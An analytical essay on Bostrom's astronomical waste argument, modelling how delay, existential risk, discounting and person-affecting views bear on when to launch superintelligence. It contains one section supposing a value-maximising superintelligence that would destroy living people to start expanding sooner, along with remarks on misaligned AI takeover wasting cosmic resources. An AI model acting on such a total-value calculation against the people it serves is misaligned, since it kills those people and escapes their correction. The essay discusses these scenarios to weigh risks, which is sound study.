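A machine whose goal was to use the whole reachable universe would lose about one part in 60 billion of it by delaying a month. People who hope to fill the same universe with good lives lose the same share for every month they delay setting out. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed, although his figures seem at first to support the fastest possible progress.

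### How many lives a second of delay costs

Bostrom thought that Ćirković's estimate of the loss relied on technology far beyond anything known, so he made a lower one, using only machines that engineers had at least outlined. It has three inputs:

- 10¹³ stars in the Virgo Supercluster, another name for the Local Supercluster
- 10⁴² operations per second from computers powered by each star
- 10¹⁷ operations per second to simulate a human brain

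Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives 10³⁸ minds running at once. If each lives for a century, a century's delay prevents 10³⁸ lives. A century contains about 3 × 10⁹ seconds, so each second of delay prevents about 3 × 10²⁸ lives, which Bostrom rounds to 10²⁹.

A star like the Sun emits enough energy to run 10²⁵ of these minds on 40 watts each, less than half of what a human body uses. If each operation erases one bit, it could use more than 100,000 times Landauer's limit at room temperature. Most stars are dimmer than the Sun, but even one with a tenth of its output would leave a wide margin. The engineering and philosophical steps are weaker. The figure of 10⁴² comes from an unpublished manuscript on planet-sized computers, which would require molecular nanotechnology, and nobody knows whether a simulated brain would have a life worth counting.

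Bostrom's more cautious estimate avoids both problems by assuming 10 billion biological people around an average star. That makes 10²³ people in the supercluster, or about 3 × 10¹³ lives lost per second of delay. These people would need habitats but almost none of the starlight.

Nobody could reach most of those stars for millions of years, however fast technology advanced. Bostrom's figure is the loss if settlers reach every star one second later, so that one more second of each star's light goes unused. Delaying a technology that settlers don't need for the journey adds nothing to this loss.

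### Why the same figures favour caution

On the larger estimate, bringing settlement forward by one second would create about a billion billion times as many lives as there have been people so far. Bostrom remarks that few other philanthropic causes could match this. But a catastrophe that prevented settlement would rule out all the lives it could have created over the billions of years that galaxies last.

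Suppose people have a chance *p* of eventually settling space, and the resources would support them for *T* years if they started now. If value falls in a straight line with delay, waiting *d* years leaves a fraction 1 − *d*/*T* of it. A delay that raises the chance of success by one percentage point breaks even when

(*p* + 0.01)(1 − *d*/*T*) = *p*, so *d* = 0.01*T*/(*p* + 0.01)

If *T* is a billion years and the extra percentage point raises the chance from 99 to 100 percent, *d* is 10 million years. If it raises the chance from 50 to 51 percent, *d* is nearly 20 million years. Bostrom writes that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years, and these are about the lowest numbers that support his claim.

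The number of lives per second cancels out of the formula. The exchange rate is the same whether each second of delay means losing 10²⁹ lives or 10¹³, because the loss from extinction grows in the same proportion. The huge figures show how much is at stake, but they are not a reason for haste.

The straight line is correct only if people would use resources at a steady rate until a fixed end date and value each year equally. Bostrom says that his conclusion holds with some discounting of later goods, but the discount rate has to be low. At a discount rate of 1 percent a year, a one-year delay reduces the value of the whole future by 1 percent, so a percentage point of safety is worth only about one year of delay. At one part in a million a year, a percentage point is worth 10,000 years of delay, which is longer than any delay people are likely to consider.

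Diminishing value has the opposite effect. On the bounded measure used earlier, a future with 10²⁴ lives is so close to the limit that losing a billionth of them would barely reduce its value, while losing all of them would still eliminate that value. People who doubt that more lives keep adding value should therefore be even less concerned about delay.

### The cost in lost galaxies

Bostrom's estimate covers one supercluster and assumes that the deadline is when its stars burn out. The expansion of space sets another deadline, since it puts about one five-billionth of the reachable galaxies out of reach each year. At that rate, raising the chance of success by one percentage point is worth 50 million years of delay if success is already nearly certain, and about 100 million if the chance is 50%.

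Ord likewise points out that a year's delay would be worthwhile if it improved the chance of reaching the launch date, or what the civilisation achieved in each galaxy, by one part in 5 billion. He says the same of the speed of its spacecraft, though a third of that improvement would be enough because the volume within reach grows with the cube of the speed.

If starlight is the only usable source of energy, idle stars bring the combined loss to roughly one part in 4 billion a year. If black holes can extract energy from matter as efficiently as Ord suggests, nearly all the loss from waiting comes from the galaxies.

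The table shows how much a delay would have to raise the chance of success to make up for the value lost by waiting, assuming success is already likely.

| Delay | If resources last a billion years | If only lost galaxies matter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 5 billion |
| 100 years | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 50 million |
| 10,000 years | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1 million years | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
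| 10 million years | 1 in 100 | 1 in 500 |

### How long to wait for a safer superintelligence

An intelligence explosion could bring space settlement much sooner. If it saved 1,000 years compared with ordinary progress, it would keep about one five-millionth of the reachable galaxies from moving out of reach. On an additive view, that would justify at most about a one-in-5-million extra risk of losing everything. If a misaligned system's future kept a quarter of the value, as Christiano guesses it might, the acceptable extra risk would be a third higher.

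The best time to launch depends on how quickly the risk is falling. Let *x* be the chance that a launch now would end in disaster, *r* the rate at which safety work reduces that chance, and *h* the share of the future's value that each year of waiting costs for any reason. Waiting a little longer improves the chance of success at a rate of *rx* and costs *h*(1 − *x*). The two are equal when

*x* = *h*/(*h* + *r*)

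and that is the moment to launch. The table applies this rule to a risk that starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year.

| What each year of waiting costs | Risk at the best launch date | Length of the wait |
|---|---|---|
| Only the galaxies that slip out of reach | 1 in 530 million | 175 years |
| A 1-in-10,000 chance of some other catastrophe | 0.09 percent | 51 years |
| A 1-in-1,000 chance | 0.9 percent | 29 years |
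| A 1-in-100 chance | 9 percent | 8 years |

If losing galaxies were the only downside of delay, people would wait until a disaster was almost impossible. That would take less than two centuries if the risk fell by a steady 10 percent a year, though real progress would probably slow down before then. In the other rows, the danger of waiting comes from things like war or engineered diseases, which might destroy civilisation before it had a superintelligence to help. Each year, even the smallest of those dangers reduces the future's expected value by 500,000 times as much as the lost galaxies do.

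In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighs the same two kinds of danger. He was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, although he calls any such estimate very speculative.

Launching sooner is better if waiting adds almost no safety. When *r* is zero, the rule favors launching at once whatever the risk, because a launch next century would be just as dangerous. But this assumes that people have to launch eventually. If they could settle the galaxies without a superintelligence, they could take a million years longer and lose only 0.02 percent of the galaxies. On an additive view, giving up superintelligence would then be better than accepting even a 1 percent risk.

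Moving faster is also better if delay makes disaster more likely. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, lists many ways a pause in AI development could backfire. It might drive the work into secret programmes or less careful countries. Computer hardware might keep improving during the pause, making progress dangerously sudden once it ended. The authority enforcing a worldwide pause might become totalitarian, or a temporary ban might become permanent. If a ten-year pause added one percentage point to the risk of losing everything, that would do as much harm as losing the galaxies that slip out of reach over 50 million years.

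The waste argument therefore supports whatever pace gives the best odds of a good long-run future, which might be a fast one. But it rules out treating the fact that stars are burning unused as a reason to hurry.

### Counting only the people who exist

The argument counts the loss of possible future lives as a reason to act. On what Bostrom calls a person-affecting view, we have obligations only to people who exist now or will come to exist, and failing to create a happy person harms no one. Extinction would then be bad for the people it killed, but preventing future generations would not make it worse.

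In the 2003 paper, Bostrom considers what this implies if nobody alive will live long enough to use the resources of space. Sudden extinction would then take perhaps 40 years of life, on average, from about 6 billion people. He calls this a large disaster, comparable to poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it would be very important but would not outweigh everything else.

The answer changes if some people alive today might live to benefit from space settlement. Bostrom thinks technological forecasts are too unreliable to justify putting the chance of this below about 1 percent. A 1 percent chance of living a billion subjective years has an expected value of 10 million years, far more than the 40 years. This argument depends on whether more resources would keep improving a person's life. Bill Gates does not seem dramatically better off than many people with far less money, but advanced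 technology might let people use resources to live longer and gain greater mental powers.

On this version of the view, safety and speed both matter, because people can miss the benefits by dying of old age or in a catastrophe. Bostrom writes that a total utilitarian, who wants as much well-being as possible whoever has it, should always choose safety when it conflicts with speed, while a person-affecting utilitarian has to weigh the two. *Superintelligence 27*, a discussion of part of Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*, also notes that the person-affecting perspective favours speed because advanced technology might save people who would otherwise die within the century.

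### Bostrom's timing model

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom works out this trade-off in detail. About 170,000 people die every day, and he argues that a superintelligence might cure the diseases and ageing that kill most of them. He therefore compares launching one to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette.

His simplest model has only two options, to launch now or never. Without superintelligence, people have an average of 40 years left. With it, everyone who survived the launch would have the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 1 in 1,400, and so could expect to live another 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

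1,400(1 − *x*) > 40

which is true for any risk below 97 percent. The threshold depends heavily on the promised cure for ageing. If a successful launch gave people only 60 years instead of 40, it would drop to 33 percent.

In the next model, people can wait while safety improves. The best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

*x* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*)

where *m*₀ is today's death rate of 1 in 40 a year, *m*₁ is the later rate of 1 in 1,400, and *r* is again the rate of safety progress. This is almost the same rule as before, with people's yearly chance of dying in place of the galaxies' yearly chance of slipping out of reach. That chance is more than 100 million times larger. With a risk that starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait shrinks from 175 years to 8 months.

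| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch once the risk is below | Wait from 20 percent | Wait from 50 percent | Wait from 95 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 69 percent | none | none | 31 years |
| 10 percent | 19 percent | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50 percent | 3.4 percent | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90 percent | 1 percent | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2 years |

The online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives 14.3 years for the top right-hand case, but its own formula gives 31. The error doesn't affect the pattern. The wait is shorter when progress is very fast, because people soon have most of the safety they can get, or very slow, because waiting achieves little.

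Binder's earlier model has a similar implication. Selfish actors who value their own survival should accept larger gambles than would be best for humanity, so giving them better safety techniques might not always reduce existential risk. An actor who would otherwise have waited might go ahead with a launch if a new technique made it somewhat safer.

Bostrom then adds complications and concludes that they don't overturn the basic result. That conclusion is fair when safety improves quickly, but less so when progress is slow. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by only 1 percent a year, launching at once is best in the basic model. Discounting later years of life at 3 percent makes a 29-year wait best, because the long lives after a successful launch then count for much less. If those lives are also twice as good as today's, launching at once is best again. If people value extra years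 less when they already have many, the best wait becomes about four years.

The right timing also differs between people. Those who are old, ill or very poor have less to lose from an early launch, and some will die if it comes late. Giving extra weight to the worst-off would therefore usually favour going faster. A medical breakthrough would strengthen the case for waiting. If medicine were certain to cut death rates by 90 percent within five years, fewer people would die during a 50-year wait than die in ten years at today's rates.

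In a more detailed version, the speed of safety progress varies over time. Until a system capable of superintelligence exists, researchers can study only its predecessors. Once it exists, they can test it directly and perhaps use it to help with research, so Bostrom expects a few weeks or months of very rapid progress followed by slower gains. A pause then would improve safety more per month than an earlier one. In many of his scenarios, the best policy is therefore to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

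### Objections to the timing model

Critics in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argue that its conclusion is built into its moral premise. One writes that if humanity should gamble almost anything on immortality for the present generation, and only AI can provide it, then of course humanity should gamble on AI. Bostrom replies that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it may be one part of a more plausible moral outlook. He also thinks governments behave more as if they cared about their current citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live.

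Critics can reasonably reply that people alive today care about what happens after they die, often including whether humanity continues. An analysis of what is best for existing people could give weight to those wishes without counting unborn people directly. Bostrom's model counts years of life and their quality, so it treats dying along with one's family and whole society as no worse for a person than an ordinary death at the same age. He does discuss concern for relatives, but suggests that wishes for one's children and for one's parents might roughly cancel out.

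The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent. He doubts that most people would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000, and he thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds a superintelligence. He also accuses Bostrom of making a reckless case for speed while leaving himself room to deny that he recommends it. The paper states its limits repeatedly, but it also says without qualification that surgery is the appropriate analogy, even though surgeons normally get the patient's consent before operating.

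The model treats death as the worst outcome. Some commenters worry more about a world in which a few people control the superintelligence and keep everyone else in servitude. Suppose failure meant 1,400 years as bad as the years after a successful launch would be good. The simplest model would then favour a launch only when

1,400(1 − *x*) − 1,400*x* > 40

so the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97 percent to just under 49 percent.

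Another commenter asks why Bostrom compares so many rates of safety progress but never estimates the chance that ordinary medicine will defeat ageing first. Bostrom agrees that progress in longevity medicine, or in freezing people for later revival, would be a good reason to wait longer, but notes that research on ageing has been slow and that very few people have chosen to be frozen. If an alternative could save a large share of the people now alive, the person-affecting case for speed would be much weaker.

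### Sacrificing living people to save time

Even a superintelligence that did exactly what its makers asked could endanger living people if they asked it to create as much total value as possible. Once settlement was safe, any further delay would prevent lives that could have existed. On Bostrom's biological estimate, a delay of less than a thousandth of a second would prevent as many potential lives as there are people on Earth, and on the digital estimate, less than a billionth of a billionth of a second would be enough.

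If keeping the Earth habitable slowed the system's first factories by a month, the loss in the Virgo Supercluster alone would be about 8 × 10¹⁹ biological lives, or 10 billion times the present population. A system that only added up lives would use the Earth's matter to start sooner. It would make no difference to the people killed whether the galaxies later held good lives or paperclips, and most people would regard the outcome as a catastrophe even if they accepted every step of the calculation.

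Even this system has a reason to hold back, because a month's delay would lose only about one part in 60 billion of the reachable galaxies. If people could correct a mistake in its goals, and keeping them alive reduced the chance of ruining the whole future by more than that, sparing them would produce more value on average. People who expected to be sacrificed might also fight the system or refuse to build it. But this protection would disappear if the system could be nearly certain that people would never improve its chances.

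The system might try to avoid the conflict by scanning everyone's brain and running the minds on computers, or by storing genetic material and raising new people elsewhere. But raising new people would not bring back the ones it had killed, and philosophers disagree about whether a scanned mind would be the same person. Many people would refuse. Asking everyone and respecting their answers could take months or years, and by the system's own estimate, more lives would be lost to that delay than the Earth has ever held.

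A more direct solution is to give the system a goal besides maximizing total value. If it gave the survival of living people a ten-billionth of the weight it gave to filling every reachable galaxy, it would accept a month's delay to keep them alive. A strict rule against killing would also work. Either would reduce total value very little on an additive view, but someone would have to include it in the system's goals before launch. Bostrom allows for mixed moral views of this kind in his 2003 paper, and says that whether they lead to the utilitarian conclusions depends on what they add to utilitarianism.

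In a universe with finite resources, a policy of sacrificing the present for a greater future would eventually have to end. This answers the objection that each generation would give way to the next and nobody would ever enjoy the result. But if energy really does support far more computation once the universe is colder, a system that maximized only the total might keep putting off good lives for more than a trillion years.

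## What human survival is worth if the resources may be wasted

The timing formulas used a single chance of success, but success takes two things. Humanity has to survive until a superintelligence exists, and someone then has to use the resources well. Let *p* be the chance that humanity avoids extinction before superintelligence, *q* the chance that someone then uses the resources well, and *V* the value of the future if both happen. If every other future is worth nothing, the expected value is

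*pqV*

If *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.1, the future is worth 0.09*V*. Raising *p* by one percentage point adds 0.01 × 0.1 × *V*, or 0.001*V*. Raising *q* by one percentage point adds 0.01 × 0.9 × *V*, or 0.009*V*, nine times as much. The table keeps *p* at 0.9 and varies *q*.

| Chance of good use (*q*) | One more point of survival | One more point of good use | Removing all extinction risk | Removing all risk of waste |
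|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 0.009*V* | 0.009*V* | 0.09*V* | 0.09*V* |
| 50 percent | 0.005*V* | 0.009*V* | 0.05*V* | 0.45*V* |
| 10 percent | 0.001*V* | 0.009*V* | 0.01*V* | 0.81*V* |
| 1 percent | 0.0001*V* | 0.009*V* | 0.001*V* | 0.89*V* |

A lower estimate of *q* makes survival alone worth less. It makes preventing the waste altogether worth more, because each percentage point of good use has the same value and there are more points to gain. Step 6 of the resource argument is therefore right that survival alone matters less if waste is likely, but people have to survive to prevent the waste.

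The gap between the two kinds of effort shrinks if wasted futures are worth something. If they kept a quarter of the value, as Christiano guesses for misaligned systems, raising the probability of survival by one percentage point would add 0.00325*V*, and raising the probability of good use by one point would add 0.00675*V*, about twice as much.

### If nobody can prevent the waste

Suppose that *q* is 0.1 and people cannot change it. All effort on behalf of the far future should then go into survival, because *p* is the only number they can affect. If *V* is 10²⁴ good lives, each percentage point added to the probability of survival adds 10²¹ good lives in expectation. Even if *q* is one in a billion, a percentage point adds 10¹³, more than a thousand times the number of people alive today.

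So a fixed *q* defeats the case for survival only if *q* is almost exactly zero or if tiny chances of enormous value don't count. For example, if *q* were one in a billion, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point would add only a hundred-billionth of the maximum value a future can have on the bounded measure used earlier.

Even if *q* were zero, the far future could still matter to the decision, because people might be unable to make a superintelligence use resources well but able to avoid building one. The far future would be irrelevant only if people could do neither. In that case, if a worthless takeover were certain to come eventually, everything good would have to happen before it, so delaying it by a century would add a century of human life.

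### What one safer century buys

Survival may be worth less than longtermists suppose even if nobody wastes the resources, because a civilisation that escapes one danger may fall to the next. Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, starts with a simple model of this. Every century of human existence has the same value *v*, every century carries the same risk *r* of an existential catastrophe, and every such catastrophe means extinction. The chance of getting through *n* centuries is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, so the future is worth

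*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

A risk of 20 percent per century gives only four centuries' worth of value, compared with 999 for a risk of 0.1 percent.

Now suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leave later risks alone. The chance of getting through the century rises by *fr*. Getting through it brings this century's value plus the value of everything afterwards, which is *v* + *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, or simply *v*/*r*. The gain is therefore

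*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*

The value of cutting the risk by a given fraction does not depend on how high the risk is. A higher risk gives people more danger to remove, but it shortens the future they save by the same proportion. Halving the risk from 20 percent to 10 is worth exactly as much as halving it from 2 percent to 1, and removing all of it is worth one century.

The case for reducing the risk is weaker still for pessimists if people can cut it only by a fixed amount. A cut of 0.1 percentage points is worth half a century when the risk is 0.2 percent, but only six months when it is 20 percent. Many longtermists believe both that the risk is very high and that reducing it has astronomical value, but Thorstad argues that, in this model, the first belief counts against the second.

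A century of human survival is still worth a great deal by ordinary standards. Removing a tenth of this century's risk would be as valuable as ten years of life for the whole human population. But removing only a trillionth of the risk would be worth a trillionth of a century, and Thorstad suggests that lifting several people out of poverty might do more good.

Later centuries could be worth more than this one, especially if people settle space. Settlers who expand in every direction at a constant speed fill a volume that grows with the cube of time. If value grows at that rate, it can restore the astronomical value of reducing risk, but only for people who already think the risk is low. Thorstad calculates that cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 60 times the value of the present century if the risk is 20 percent per century, and about 75 billion times if it is 0.02 percent.

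Constant risk would also reverse the conclusion of the exhaustion argument. Of the two civilisations compared earlier, the fast one would have 10²³ good lives in each of ten centuries, and the slow one 10¹⁴ in each of 10 billion centuries. If both faced a 20 percent risk in every century, the expected number of lives would be about 3.6 × 10²³ for the fast one and only 4 × 10¹⁴ for the slow one. Using the resources early would then be nearly a billion times better, because the slow civilisation would be very unlikely to last long enough to use them.

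### A short time of perils

Most people who think the risk is high don't expect it to stay high. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that a young technological civilisation passes through a "time of perils", and becomes much safer if it learns to manage its own powers. Suppose this lasts for *N* centuries, counting the present one, and that the risk per century afterwards falls from *r* to a much smaller *s*. The safe era is then worth *v*(1 − *s*)/*s*, and cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is worth

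*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ] + *fr*(1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻¹ × *v*(1 − *s*)/*s*

The part before the plus sign is the gain during the perilous centuries, which is at most *fv*. The rest is the gain from the safe era, which equals the extra chance of surviving this century, times the chance of surviving the other perilous centuries, times the value of the safe era. The table gives Thorstad's results, in centuries, for cutting a 20 percent risk by a tenth.

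| Risk per century after the perils | 2 perilous centuries | 10 perilous centuries | 50 perilous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 percent | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 percent | 160 | 27 | 0.1 |

His text gives 160 centuries for the case with two perilous centuries and a later risk of 0.1 percent, but his formula and table give 16. With either figure, survival has astronomical value only if the perils end soon and the time after them is extremely safe.

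Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20 percent chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. If they survive, both will live long and happy lives. The first should put a lot of effort into surviving the weekend. The second will almost certainly die anyway, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

He then examines three reasons for expecting the perils to end, and finds none of them good enough. Humanity might grow wiser, but the writers who hope for this don't explain how wisdom would reduce the risk by a factor of thousands. A government of all nations would have only about six times as many people to care about as India's or China's does now. Richer societies might spend more on safety, as Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued with an economic model, but that model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas most pessimists worry about technology.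 Safety technology can be dangerous too, since a machine that deflects asteroids away from the Earth could also aim them at it.

Settling other planets would protect people against natural disasters, but Ord puts the existential risk from natural causes over the next century at 1 in 10,000, compared with a total risk of 1 in 6. He attributes most of that total to engineered diseases and misaligned AI. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would stop a superintelligence able to control all life on Earth.

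### Could a superintelligence end the perils?

In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI could end the time of perils by putting civilisation under a single controller. This possibility matters most for the resource argument because that argument already assumes such a controller could exist.

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a Forethought paper, describes how people could give an AI system the job of enforcing a constitution and use backup copies to keep its goals from drifting, as in Shulman's probes. Settled star systems might also be easy to defend because they are far apart and hard to target, and their owners could put up dust clouds or make the scorched-earth threat that Sandberg describes.

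Thorstad accepts that distances of many light years could protect our remote descendants, but he expects them to take many millennia to spread that far. An industrial explosion could let them spread much sooner, since it might harness the Sun's whole energy output within a century or two, and a fast probe would take only years to reach the nearest stars.

Still, backups protect a system's goals against decay but not against mistakes in the goals themselves. A world with several rival superintelligences might be no safer than the present one. A risk estimate as low as one in a million per century is hard to justify for a machine that nobody has built.

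A superintelligence able to make future centuries very safe could do so whatever its goals were. A runaway system that valued paperclips, for example, would protect them as carefully as a friendly system would protect people. The value of the safe era therefore has to be multiplied by *q*, the probability that its resources are put to good use. If the risk is 20 percent this century and one in a million per century afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth, to 18 percent, is worth about 20,000 centuries when good use is certain. It is worth about 2,000 centuries if *q* is 0.1, and about four years if *q* is one in a million.

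### Must the future be either superb or worthless?

Bostrom once proposed a rule of thumb for people who want to do as much good as possible: maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that this rule, which Bostrom calls Maxipok, leaves out too much. Suppose an action changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe from *P* to *P*′, and the value of a future without catastrophe from *K* to *K*′. The total gain is

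*P*′*K*′ − *PK* = (*P*′ − *P*)*K* + *P*′(*K*′ − *K*)

Maxipok uses only the term before the plus sign. In the paper's example, a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from 1 percent to zero, but its authoritarian rule would make the whole future 5 percent less valuable. Following maxipok would mean choosing the government, even though that lowers the expected value from 99 percent to 95 percent of what a safe, free future would be worth.

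The rule would be safe to follow if almost every possible future were either superb or nearly worthless, because an action could then do little except shift probability between the two groups. *Beyond Existential Risk* uses the name Dichotomy for the claim that futures divide this way, and considers three defences of it.

One reason to expect humanity to use its resources well is that any decent civilisation will eventually find out what is good and pursue it. Very rich people soon run out of ways to benefit themselves, so even a weak wish to do good might direct most of their spending. But they might prefer to collect galaxies or build endless temples to a favourite god. A dictator who suspected that moral arguments would change his mind could avoid hearing them.

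Another defence is that value has an upper limit that most good futures would approach. The limit would have to be low enough for ordinary success to reach it, but high enough that the present world falls far short. Tarsney and Thomas showed that a bounded view also behaves much like an additive one if the universe already contains enough lives.

The third is that the best use of resources might be thousands of times better than any ordinary good use. A galaxy of contented people would then count as almost total waste, even without a runaway superintelligence. The evidence is limited. In one survey, more than half of the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense, which may mean that the intensity of experiences varies very widely. But few people would give up ten years as good as the best moments of their lives for a gamble that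 offered a one-in-a-thousand chance of ten years of the best possible experience and ten neutral years otherwise.

Even if one of these defences worked, different groups might divide the galaxies among themselves. If the groups that used resources well held 30 percent, the future would be neither superb nor worthless, and a small change in their share at settlement could last as long as the stars. This objection is weakest for a single runaway superintelligence that cares about only one thing, because it would share nothing. A dichotomy may describe the choice between that outcome and all others fairly well, but it is little help in judging how good the others would be.

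In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) uses a model like *pqV* to argue that those other futures deserve more attention. He puts the chance of survival this century above 80 percent and expects a surviving civilisation to achieve less than 10 percent of the value of the best feasible future. If the figures were exactly 80 and 10 percent, removing every threat to survival would gain 2 percent of the best future's value, while making every surviving future as good as possible would gain 72 percent.

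MacAskill counts a takeover by a worthless AI as a failure to survive, whereas in the *pqV* model it lowers *q*. His figures therefore compare preventing both extinction and such a takeover with improving the futures that avoid both. They don't show that preventing extinction matters less than preventing such a takeover. He and Philip Trammell guess that work on improving those futures is 10 to 100 times more neglected than work on survival, but 10 to 100 times harder to make progress on, so they place the two in the same range of priority.

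Their supplement to the essays argues that survival may be worth less than *pqV* implies because *p* and *q* probably rise and fall together. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. A well-run world has a 2 percent risk of catastrophe and would achieve 19 percent of the best future if it survived, while a badly run one has a 38 percent risk and would achieve 1 percent. The average of the two futures is 10 percent. But if someone prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, the odds are 19 to 1 that the world was badly run, so the future they save has an expected value of 1.9 percent, about a fifth of what the average suggests.

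### What other civilisations would do with the galaxies

Another civilisation might use the galaxies that people never reach, although the discussion so far has counted them as lost. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), Hanson and colleagues model "grabby" civilisations, which expand quickly and visibly change the regions they control. They try to explain why humans have appeared so early in a universe whose stars will burn for trillions of years. If grabby civilisations will soon fill space, our early appearance is no longer puzzling, because a species like ours could only arise before then.

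The model also explains why we don't see them. If they expand at nearly the speed of light, the first light from their territory reaches observers only shortly before they do, so most observers see an empty sky. We would have a good chance of seeing them long before they arrived if they expanded slowly.

Direct evidence about expanding civilisations is scarce. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) reports that an infrared survey for galaxies that turn much of their starlight into waste heat found no obvious cases, but suggests that expansion might be hard to see. Our prior assumptions about how often expanding civilisations appear are "radically uncertain", according to *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020).

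Their existence would change what human survival is worth. Suppose others would take a share *A* of our reachable galaxies if nothing from Earth did, and that each side gets half of any region both would have settled. Expansion from Earth then gains 1 − *A*/2 of the galaxies and costs the others *A*/2. If Earth's descendants achieve a fraction *q* of the possible value in each galaxy, and the others a fraction *a*, the difference that Earth makes is

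*q*(1 − *A*/2) − *aA*/2

as a share of *V*. MacAskill and Trammell think there is about an even chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe if we didn't. With *A* at one half:

- if *q* and *a* are both 0.1, Earth adds 0.05, half of what it would add in an empty universe
- if *q* is 0.1 and *a* is 0.5, Earth subtracts 0.05
- if *q* is zero and *a* is 0.1, Earth subtracts 0.025

A superintelligence that wasted everything would therefore be worse for the universe than a plague that killed every human. The plague would leave the galaxies, and perhaps the Earth, for others to use. MacAskill and Trammell think it more likely than not that another species here would eventually develop a civilisation. The possibility that others would use the resources strengthens the case for preventing the waste and weakens the case for survival alone. The conclusion reverses if the others would fill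 their galaxies with suffering, because *a* would then be negative and a superintelligence that wasted the resources would do some good by taking them first.

### Would a settled future be good?

Torres argues in a 2018 Nautilus article that people could also settle the galaxies themselves and make life there miserable. Settlers on different worlds would change their bodies and minds until they became separate species with separate religions, languages and politics. They would find it hard to trust each other, and even peaceful neighbours would arm themselves against a possible attack, which would look like preparing for one.

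On Earth, governments keep such fears in check, but a police force that takes decades to arrive is useless. A message to a planet 20 light years away takes 20 years, and a ship travelling at a quarter of light speed takes 80. Torres doubts that deterrence could replace government, because a victim might not know which of billions of civilisations to punish.

In a reply, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, Ćirković objects that aggression is a product of natural selection, which beings that design their own descendants would leave behind. He also thinks war between stars would rarely be worthwhile. Defenders could prepare for years and destroy whatever the attackers came for, while billions of unowned stars would be available without a fight. Torres mentions weapons that could destroy whole galaxies, but Ćirković calculates that pulling the Milky Way's stars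 apart would take all the mass-energy of more than 3,000 Suns.

His points about distance and defence are stronger than his point about aggression. Torres's settlers arm themselves out of distrust, which doesn't require an inherited instinct, and Hanson's race shows how selection could continue among machines. But both writers describe many independent civilisations. A single superintelligence with stable goals would have no neighbours to fear, and whether its future was good would depend on the minds it chose to create.

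*Should we colonize (interstellar) space?* (Gottlieb, 2023) borrows a framework from David Althaus that compares the expected ratio of happiness to suffering with the amount of happiness needed to make up for one unit of suffering. The second number comes from a thought experiment about creating a new world where 100 people suffer extremely and everyone else lives in a utopia. A person who would create that world only if the utopia had at least 1,000 inhabitants needs ten units of happiness for each unit of suffering.

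MacAskill tentatively estimates that suffering deserves 4 to 10 times as much weight as happiness. Suppose people live happily on 5 percent of the resources, a superintelligence uses 1 percent for minds that suffer as intensely as the people are happy, and the rest supports no minds. The future is then good on balance if suffering gets 4 times the weight of happiness, but bad if it gets 10 times.

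Gottlieb is cautiously hopeful because much of the suffering people cause is a side effect of getting something else cheaply. Nobody runs a factory farm to make animals suffer, and settlers in space would have good reason to grow meat without animals, since raising cattle there would be impractical. This hope depends on the painless method also being cheaper. Gottlieb thinks we should settle space, but he isn't especially confident about it.

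On some moral views, the value of human survival depends on very unlikely futures. If happiness can add only a limited amount of value but suffering can subtract without limit, a good civilisation around one star may already be near the maximum, while suffering around all 10²² reachable stars would be 10²² times as bad as suffering around one. *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that on such a view, humanity's survival would be bad in expectation if the chance of the worst outcome were even slightly more than one in 10²², and treats this as a problem for the view. For anyone who takes the danger seriously, the practical response is to make that outcome less likely, which people can do only if they survive.

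### Reasons that need no galaxies

Human extinction would kill about 8 billion people, and that alone justifies a great deal of effort to prevent it. The US government values preventing one death at around $10 million. By that standard, Americans should be willing to spend more than $3 trillion to lower the risk of a catastrophe that would kill them all by 0.1 percentage points, even if they cared about nobody else. MacAskill and Trammell put the figure at over $1 trillion. They don't expect anyone to spend that much, but they take it as a sign of how much people would want to reduce the risk if they understood it.

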